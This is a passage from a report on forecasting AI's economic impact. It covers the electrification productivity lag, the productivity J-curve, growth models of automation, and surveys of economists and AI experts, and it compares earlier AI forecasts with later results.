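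The table shows the spread of motors alongside Devine's productivity figures for American manufacturing. The 1919 share of power comes from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
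| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

David's main explanation was that manufacturers had no reason to scrap factories that still worked. Most of the benefit required a new building or layout, and a firm that had recently paid for shafts and belts would lose money by replacing them early. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, which took years of practice.

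Cheap electricity also arrived late. Figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing* show that factories generated their own electricity for nearly two thirds of their motor capacity in 1909, but bought it for nearly two thirds by 1929. David and Wright say that the price of bought electricity fell substantially in real terms after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations and connected their networks. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants around unit drive.

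David and Wright estimate that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few industries cannot account for it. They credit other changes as well as electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Other manufacturers were also copying Henry Ford's assembly line, a separate invention that was easier to run on electric power.

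Across the whole private sector, TFP rose by only about 22 per cent over the decade, or 2 per cent a year, because farming and several other sectors gained much less than manufacturing.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea that factories were slow to learn to use electricity. Fiszbein and colleagues studied industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, comparing those that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity was already growing faster in the power-intensive industries by 1900. By 1920 it had grown about 10 per cent faster than in industries with low energy needs, beyond any such difference farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive firms near plants had also bought more machinery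 and changed their mix of workers. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay. They conclude that electricity had a rapid effect where power was cheap, even though its effect on the nation as a whole was slow.

*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina, also found that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who didn't, and it linked delays to power transmission and finance. Neither study rules out David's explanation. A relative gain of 10 per cent is small compared with the 72 per cent rise in output per hour in the 1920s, so the early adopters near hydropower may not yet have seen most of the benefits of redesign.

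If firms mostly waited for their old factories to wear out, any technology that requires firms to reorganise could have a long delay. If they mostly waited for cheap power, AI could avoid much of that delay because it reaches offices over existing networks.

### Computers and hidden investment

Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973. From the mid-1990s it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade, which seemed to support David's earlier comparison with electricity. Growth then fell back to roughly its earlier rate.

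*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists, among the common explanations for what became known as the Solow paradox, that computers were a relatively small share of output and of the capital stock. Firms could have earned excellent returns on their computers without raising national output much.

Another explanation is that the statistics missed part of what firms were producing. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies this explanation to general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Suppose a company starts taking orders online. Its staff spend months writing software, changing procedures and teaching customers to use the new system. The statistics count their hours as an input but leave out most of what they produce, so productivity seems to fall. Later the company sells more with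 the same measured inputs, and productivity seems to rise faster than it really does, because the statistics also leave out the software and know-how behind the gain. A graph of the error dips and then climbs, in a J shape.

For one type of capital, the error is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a unit of investment and λ is its full value to the firm, including the hidden assets that come with it. The first bracket is therefore the hidden value per dollar spent. The second is the share of output that firms invest in this capital. The third is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

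Suppose firms spend 2 per cent of output on a new technology, and each dollar brings two dollars of hidden assets. In an early year, investment grows by 30 per cent and the stock by 20 per cent. The error is 2 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.20), so measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Years later, investment grows by 2 per cent and the stock by 7 per cent, so measured growth is 0.2 points too high.

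Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate the hidden assets. If investors value a company at two dollars more for each extra dollar of research spending on its books, the difference may reflect assets that accountants don't record. In the published version of their paper (2021), they calculated that, after adjusting for computer hardware and software, American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is only a small part of the fall in growth after the boom.

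Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count the extra value as hidden assets in either case. A larger problem for forecasters is that the bottom of a J-curve looks the same as a failed technology, because in both cases firms spend heavily and measured productivity disappoints. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge that the technology's promise might be unfounded.

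They also tested whether AI could explain the slowdown in American economic growth before 2017. This explanation would have required between 2.7 and 4.1 dollars of hidden investment for every dollar that firms visibly spent on AI. They thought this ratio plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent much less.

### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the direct gain in productivity is roughly those tasks' share of total costs multiplied by their average cost saving. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. For example, if a task accounts for 10 per cent of all costs and becomes 30 per cent cheaper, total costs fall by 3 per cent.

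The economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the tasks in the American economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27 per cent. Since labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 14.4 per cent. The gain in TFP is then

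0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade, which is less than 0.1 per cent a year.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If firms used AI for all of the tasks that Acemoglu thought it could affect, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. If they used it for half of all tasks and saved 40 per cent, the gain would be 20 per cent, or nearly 2 per cent a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and his cost savings came from experiments with AI systems of the early 2020s. Current models can do far more, so an estimate that holds these inputs fixed for ten years is probably too low.

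Electricity shows another way the rule can mislead. An economist in 1895 who multiplied fuel's share of factory costs by the saving in coal would have predicted a gain of less than 1 per cent. To apply the rule correctly, the economist would have needed the saving in a factory redesigned around motors, which nobody could measure until such factories existed. For the same reason, experiments that give AI to workers in otherwise unchanged jobs may miss most of the gain.

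*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu hardly considers AI's effect on research. It argues that productivity growth might double if AI led scientists to rely more on computing power, even without any dramatic advance in AI. Acemoglu's calculation covers only the effect of making existing tasks cheaper, so it cannot be an upper limit on AI's economic impact.

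### Tasks that machines leave to people

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. When a task becomes very cheap, it also becomes a small part of total costs, and making it cheaper still brings little benefit. A simple production function shows how this limits growth:

Y = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y)

Y is total output, x is the output of tasks AI can do, and y is the output of tasks only people can do. All three start at 1. Tasks only people can do initially account for a tenth of costs.

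If AI raises x tenfold while y stays at 1, total output rises to about 5.3. If x rises a hundredfold, output rises to 9.2 and the human tasks account for 92 per cent of costs. Nearly all further growth then depends on the human tasks, because no increase in x can take output past 10.

If x doubled every year, output would rise by 82 per cent in the first year but by less than 1 per cent in the tenth. A forecaster who extended the early trend would greatly overestimate later growth, as did those who extended the growth of electricity demand in the 1960s.

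The limit of 10 assumes that y never changes, which is too strict. When machines take over the first group of tasks, the people who did them become available for other work. If they could all do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, y could rise tenfold and the limit would be 100, but in practice many would need years of training. The limit would also be 100 if nobody changed jobs but AI left only 1 per cent of costs to people.

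Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links". They fitted a much larger model of this kind to American data from 1950 onwards. In their accounts, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, so growth comes mainly from shifting tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 but existing machines had kept getting better, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines for the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to measure which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they describe as "heroic".

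### Models in which growth accelerates

Automation can also speed up technological progress. Jones and Tonetti cite Trammell and Korinek (2020), Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy among works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates both production and research.

In this argument, the supply of workers and researchers limits growth today. A richer country can buy more machines, but each one adds less if the number of workers stays the same. Extra income also does not produce a matching increase in researchers. If AI could do everything that workers and researchers do, people could buy more of both kinds of work. More output would pay for more AI, which would produce more output and more discoveries, including discoveries that improve AI.

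In a simple version of this loop, the growth rate is proportional to output. An economy that starts at 3 per cent growth a year reaches 6 per cent when it has doubled in size and 12 per cent when it has doubled again. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. After 33 years the equation gives infinite output. No real economy could reach that, so the equation must stop applying before then, but growth might become extremely fast first.

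The loop depends on several assumptions. AI has to do all the essential tasks, including building power plants and running experiments, or the tasks it can't do will again limit growth. Owners have to reinvest much of the proceeds, and governments have to let them build. Discoveries also can't get harder to make too quickly. Suppose each doubling of technology also doubles the resources available for research. The next doubling will then take less time than the last if it needs less than twice as much research, and more time if it needs more than twice as much.

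Jones and Tonetti's own model includes this loop, so they disagree less with those who expect explosive growth than it first appears. Growth reached only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 when they assumed that AI would continue the historical pattern of automation, but income became infinite around 2060 when they assumed that the whole economy would automate as fast as the computer industry has. The explosion came only after machines had taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that people must still decide which hypothesis to test even when a computer does the calculations instantly.

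These dates are tentative, because Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version, in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, also objects to the model's fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new tasks, but every task in their framework is essential, so a new one could easily reduce output. They instead represent inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor rather than an ox. This leaves little room for firms to drop tasks that machines can't do, as shops dropped much of sales assistants' work when they moved online. Bayesian Investor also expects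 faster automation, and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

Economists can't determine from past data how much the last tasks will matter. That depends on how easily an economy can substitute plentiful tasks for scarce ones, measured by the elasticity of substitution. In the production function above it is 0.5, within the 0.4 to 0.5 that a 2025 study by Alwyn Young found for capital and labour. With an elasticity of 1, the same shares would give Y = x^0.9 × y^0.1. A tenfold rise in x would then raise output 7.9 times instead of 5.3, a difference that errors in the data could hide. A thousandfold rise would raise output about 500 times instead of 9.9. Economists have had to estimate the elasticity from economies in which people still did many of the tasks, but forecasters apply it to an economy in which people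 do almost none.

Electricity and computers are better evidence about the early decades of a technology, when firms are still learning how to use it and people still do most of the work. They show that national productivity can stay flat while a technology spreads and then rise quickly. But they are only two cases, with different delays, and economists still disagree about the cause in the case of electricity. The growth models show what would follow if AI took over a given share of tasks, but they largely assume how fast this happens. To predict when explosive growth would begin, a forecaster must first predict when AI will be able to do the last essential tasks and when firms will let it.

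## Surveys that ask about AI's abilities and its effects

Someone who predicts when AI will be able to do nearly all work must still estimate how soon employers will use it and how much the economy will change. Several surveys have asked about both AI's abilities and its effects, so their results can show how much delay respondents expect between the two and what they disagree about.

### Every task and every occupation

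*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), which would arrive "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counted as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL therefore depends on whether engineers could build such machines for every occupation.

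Both definitions included an instruction to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member", and ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Read literally, these answers contradict each other, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Neither definition requires any employer to buy a machine, so the 69-year gap can't be an adoption lag unless respondents ignored the instruction.

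Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. Some respondents may have thought of adoption when they read about occupations. Others may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The questions also had different introductions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases could easily have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this would explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a disruption very likely.

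The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts varies with the level of probability, so respondents did not simply add a fixed delay to their HLMI dates. At a 10 per cent chance, the gap is only ten years, with HLMI forecast for 2027 and FAOL for 2037.

The way the researchers combined the answers also makes the later date unstable. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Suppose 45 out of 100 respondents are sure that machines will succeed within 40 years, and the other 55 spread their dates evenly over the following 300. The average curve reaches 50 per cent after about 67 years. If five of the 55 move to the first group, the curve reaches 50 per cent after 40 years. This may partly explain why the FAOL date moved from 2164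 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI date moved only from 2060 to 2047.

Even the HLMI date depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent date 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI arriving by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent date 34 years away.

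The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey in the series, which put even odds of FAOL 122 years away, also far later than HLMI. Only a survey that changes one feature of the questions at a time could show how much of the gap comes from expected delays in adoption and how much from framing. Without one, the FAOL dates are poor evidence about adoption.

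They are also out of date, since AI has already done some things that respondents in 2023 thought would take decades. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and would publish the results soon. By May 2026, the group had not posted them on its blog.

### Growth forecasts for three levels of AI

A survey can avoid some of this confusion by describing AI's abilities and then asking how they would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this with 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 "superforecasters" who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on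 average.

Respondents read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

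An ability counted only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. The researchers explained that the scenarios described abilities rather than adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems could delay its use.

Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 per cent, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 per cent, compared with the economists' 61 per cent.

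These figures are estimates of which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match. A similar question in the institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute then reported those percentages as probabilities. A respondent who was sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 25 per cent, even if they thought there was no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute later reworded its report.

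Karger and colleagues then asked respondents for economic forecasts, first based on their own views of AI progress (the "unconditional" forecasts) and then assuming each scenario. The table gives the median answers. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Labour-force participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
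|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

American GDP had grown by about 2.4 per cent a year over the previous five years, so the unconditional growth forecasts are close to the trend. They are higher than most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which cluster around 2 per cent. The economists expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth. That would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast, but growth would still be far below the 30 per cent a year that Davidson considered.

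The economists also forecast that TFP would grow by 2.0 per cent a year in the late 2020s and 2.5 per cent in the late 2040s if progress was rapid. Both figures are below the threshold of about 3 per cent in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition of transformative AI. Even if machines outperformed people at most tasks, then, the median economist expected them to fall short of that definition.

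The economists' forecasts of labour force participation differ more from official projections. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects participation to be about 62 per cent in 2050, while the economists' unconditional forecast was 58.3 per cent. Most of this gap isn't due to AI, since the economists forecast 59.2 per cent even if AI progress was slow. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI the 4.2-point difference between that figure and the 55.0 per cent forecast for rapid progress. In an adult population of about 270 million, that is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

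### How much delay the economists expected

The survey also asked how much AI would be used at work. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35 per cent of American working hours in 2024. Economists expected this share to reach 10.1 per cent in 2030 and 40 per cent in 2050 on their own view of AI progress, or 24.2 and 62 per cent if progress was rapid. Superforecasters expected only 33 per cent in 2050 even after rapid progress. In the rapid scenario AI could outdo every clerk and paralegal, but economists still expected people to work without its help for about three quarters of their hours in 2030. The measure excludes hours that AI takes over completely, so it may understate the use of AI in this scenario.

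Slow and uneven diffusion was also the reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise measured productivity. Some added that a boom in spending on data centres would not raise GDP much until the productivity gains arrived. Others cited the time needed to build power plants and data centres, or expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the benefit. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 per cent, since none ever has.

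The example of electricity is weaker evidence for any particular delay than the economists seem to have thought. Past adoption lags ranged from a few years to most of a century, and researchers still dispute why American factories took so long to benefit from electric motors. The lack of a precedent for very fast growth is better evidence, but it is of little use for predicting an economy in which machines could do most of the work, since that is also unprecedented.

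The respondents with the highest growth forecasts, the top fifth, expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these obstacles.

### Splitting up the disagreement

Two economists may forecast different growth rates because one expects better AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each reason contributes to the disagreement by splitting up the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the forecasts.

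Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for a middle forecast, a low value that the outcome had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Respondents answered once unconditionally and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of growth forecasts, then used the curves and the respondent's probability of rapid progress to work out what the respondent must have believed about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and expects growth of 4 per cent in that case but 2.4 per cent overall must expect 2 per cent otherwise, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. For between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists, depending on the question, no possible curve fitted the answers, and the researchers left these people out.

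Karger and colleagues then pooled all the curves and asked why two outcomes drawn at random from the pool would differ. They illustrate the four possible sources of difference with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent and 2.4 per cent in the same two cases. The table compares this example with the economists' real forecasts of GDP growth for 2025–29.

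| Source of variance | Share in the invented example | Share in the economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in the same scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the real forecasts came from each person's uncertainty about their own answers. Nearly all of the variance due to disagreement came from different views of what growth would be in a given scenario. Those differences produced a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points in the economists' forecasts, compared with less than 0.1 from disagreement about the pace of AI. The pattern was the same for participation, wealth inequality, unemployment and household income, and for 2050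 as well as 2030.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about whether it will arrive. But the economists did disagree about its arrival. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17 per cent and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. Their disagreement contributes so little because of how the last row of the table works. It equals

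D² × Var(p)

where p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, Var(p) is how much p varies between forecasters, and D is the difference between the average growth they expect with rapid progress and without it. In the invented example D is about 5.4 percentage points. If it were only 1 point, the same disagreement about probabilities would contribute almost thirty times less variance.

The economists' D was close to 1 point. They thought that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly, so they could disagree a lot about how likely such progress was without making very different growth forecasts. The 0.3 per cent share therefore reflects the earlier finding that economists expect modest effects, and doesn't show that they agree about AI.

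The 16.1 per cent also includes disagreement about things other than AI. Economists gave the slow and moderate scenarios 86 per cent of the probability, so those scenarios weigh heavily in the total, and within them people can disagree about immigration or trade as well as AI. But AI clearly contributes to some of the disagreement, since the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts spanned 1.6 percentage points in the rapid scenario, compared with 0.7 in the slow one and 0.8 in the moderate one.

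### Cunningham's opposite view

Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the economist Tom Cunningham. They quote him as writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's abilities would improve, and much less over its present economic impact, its rate of adoption or how well it can substitute for people.

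*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth. The lowest was Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points. A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gave 18 points, and one from Epoch AI, a research group, gave 30. These estimates assume very different levels of AI ability. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only a small share of tasks within ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's main scenario it does every task within twenty.

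Different assumptions about adoption can't account for most of this range. Even if firms used AI for every task that Acemoglu thought it could affect, his method would give a gain of only about 0.3 points a year. To get close to 18 points, he would have to assume far more capable AI. On this evidence, Cunningham seems to be right about the published models. But modellers don't always believe their models' output. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, wrote that he did not expect average American growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

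Differences in who was being compared explain much of the conflict. Cunningham's list runs from sceptics to people who study full automation. Karger and colleagues' economists were more alike, and three quarters of them gave rapid progress a probability of 20 per cent or less. A survey with more people who expected full automation soon and expected it to transform growth would show a larger D and a larger role for disagreement about AI's abilities.

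The timing of the questions also biases the result towards Karger and colleagues' conclusion. The scenarios describe abilities at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when most of the abilities in the rapid scenario might not yet exist, so growth in those years could hardly depend much on the scenario. The later forecast covers 2045 to 2049, and the scenarios leave open what AI will be able to do by then. Suppose two people both assume rapid progress to 2030, but one expects it to stop there and the other expects AI to run whole companies by 2035. The method counts the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI.

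Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters in the survey, makes a similar complaint. The forecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, so the choice between them made little difference to forecasts for 2050. The forecaster also doubts that adoption and ability can be separated more than about ten years ahead, because sufficiently capable AI could start companies without having to persuade human managers to adopt it. In a LEAP survey in February 2026, the same forecaster predicted growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050.

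Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the scenarios differently, but think this had little effect because respondents' written comments showed a broadly similar understanding. They also found that economists who thought rapid progress more likely than the typical economist made only slightly higher growth forecasts. LEAP's panel, which gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, made much the same economic forecasts. So these respondents really did see only a loose connection between how fast AI progresses by 2030 and economic growth, whether or not they were right.

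### Who answered, and what they could imagine

The close agreement between groups gives little reason to trust their forecasts, because all of them saw the same historical data beside the questions. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. Experts' judgement of AI itself is also open to doubt. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, soon after its survey closed, a new model matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 on a hard programming test.

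Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which had little effect on the results. This reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't. Bayesian Investor notes that only 30 of about 2,200 AI industry staff on the invitation list took part, and suspects that those who expected the largest effects were too busy to respond.

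Economists may also have found the rapid scenario hard to think through. They expected white-collar jobs to keep their share of the labour force, at 20 or 21 per cent, even though AI in that scenario outperforms all clerks and paralegals. They expected the blue-collar share to fall from about 13 per cent to 8 per cent by 2050. Their ranking of occupations by job growth up to 2030 showed no statistically clear change when they assumed rapid progress. Slow adoption could explain the ranking for 2030, and small samples could hide a change. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for the 2050 forecasts, because AI would by then have been able to do the work for twenty years.

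Some respondents said their forecasts had stopped meaning much. One economist, quoted by Bayesian Investor, entered 20 per cent growth for a "material utopia" but said such numbers were becoming somewhat meaningless. Others doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist. A median doesn't show these doubts, though the range of forecasts shows some of them. Assuming rapid progress, economists saw a 10 per cent chance that annual growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it would be above 7 per cent.

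### Changes of mind in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey, run between April and May 2026, that again asked about both abilities and effects. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

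The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent probability to an effect like electricity's, 24 per cent to one like agriculture's, and 11 per cent to one like that of the rise of humans. The last two total 35 per cent, the probability of an effect at least as large as agriculture's. Yet the same panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25, a rough figure because it combines two medians).

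These experts therefore thought it more likely that, by 2040, AI would have changed the world as much as agriculture did than that AGI would exist. The order was the opposite in the 2023 survey, where the date for every occupation came long after the date for every task. The experts' forecasts are consistent, because AI could have enormous effects without mastering every office job. So the forecast date for an impact need not be later than the date for an ability, if the ability is demanding enough.

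Experts' and superforecasters' expectations had risen since the previous summer. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought the most likely outcome was an effect like electricity's grew from 38 to 53 per cent in nine months. Some prominent economists have also changed their views. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Acemoglu, whose growth estimate was the lowest on Cunningham's list, had become more worried about near-term disruption because of recent advances in AI.

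## AI forecasts checked against events

Most forecasts about advanced AI are for dates still in the future, but dozens of shorter-term ones made since about 2019 can now be checked. Checking them shows whether recent forecasters have been making the same mistakes as earlier ones, though it can't settle who is right about 2050.

### Test scores and mathematics

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast developments in AI, energy, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

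| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Rapid progress in language models produced all four results, so these were not independent mistakes. The same forecasters were too optimistic about two physical technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Albright found a similar divide between information technology and physical technology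 in much older forecasts, as did Kott and Perconti.

The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, made the same kind of error. In late 2025 its median expert forecast that AI would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of only 15. The jump in the best score also overstates the advance, because earlier models had solved one problem each but three different ones between them.

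LEAP's panellists also forecast time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), one of the panellists, compares his own and other people's forecasts with the results. The table combines some of his figures with the institute's.

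| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Median expert, April–May 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

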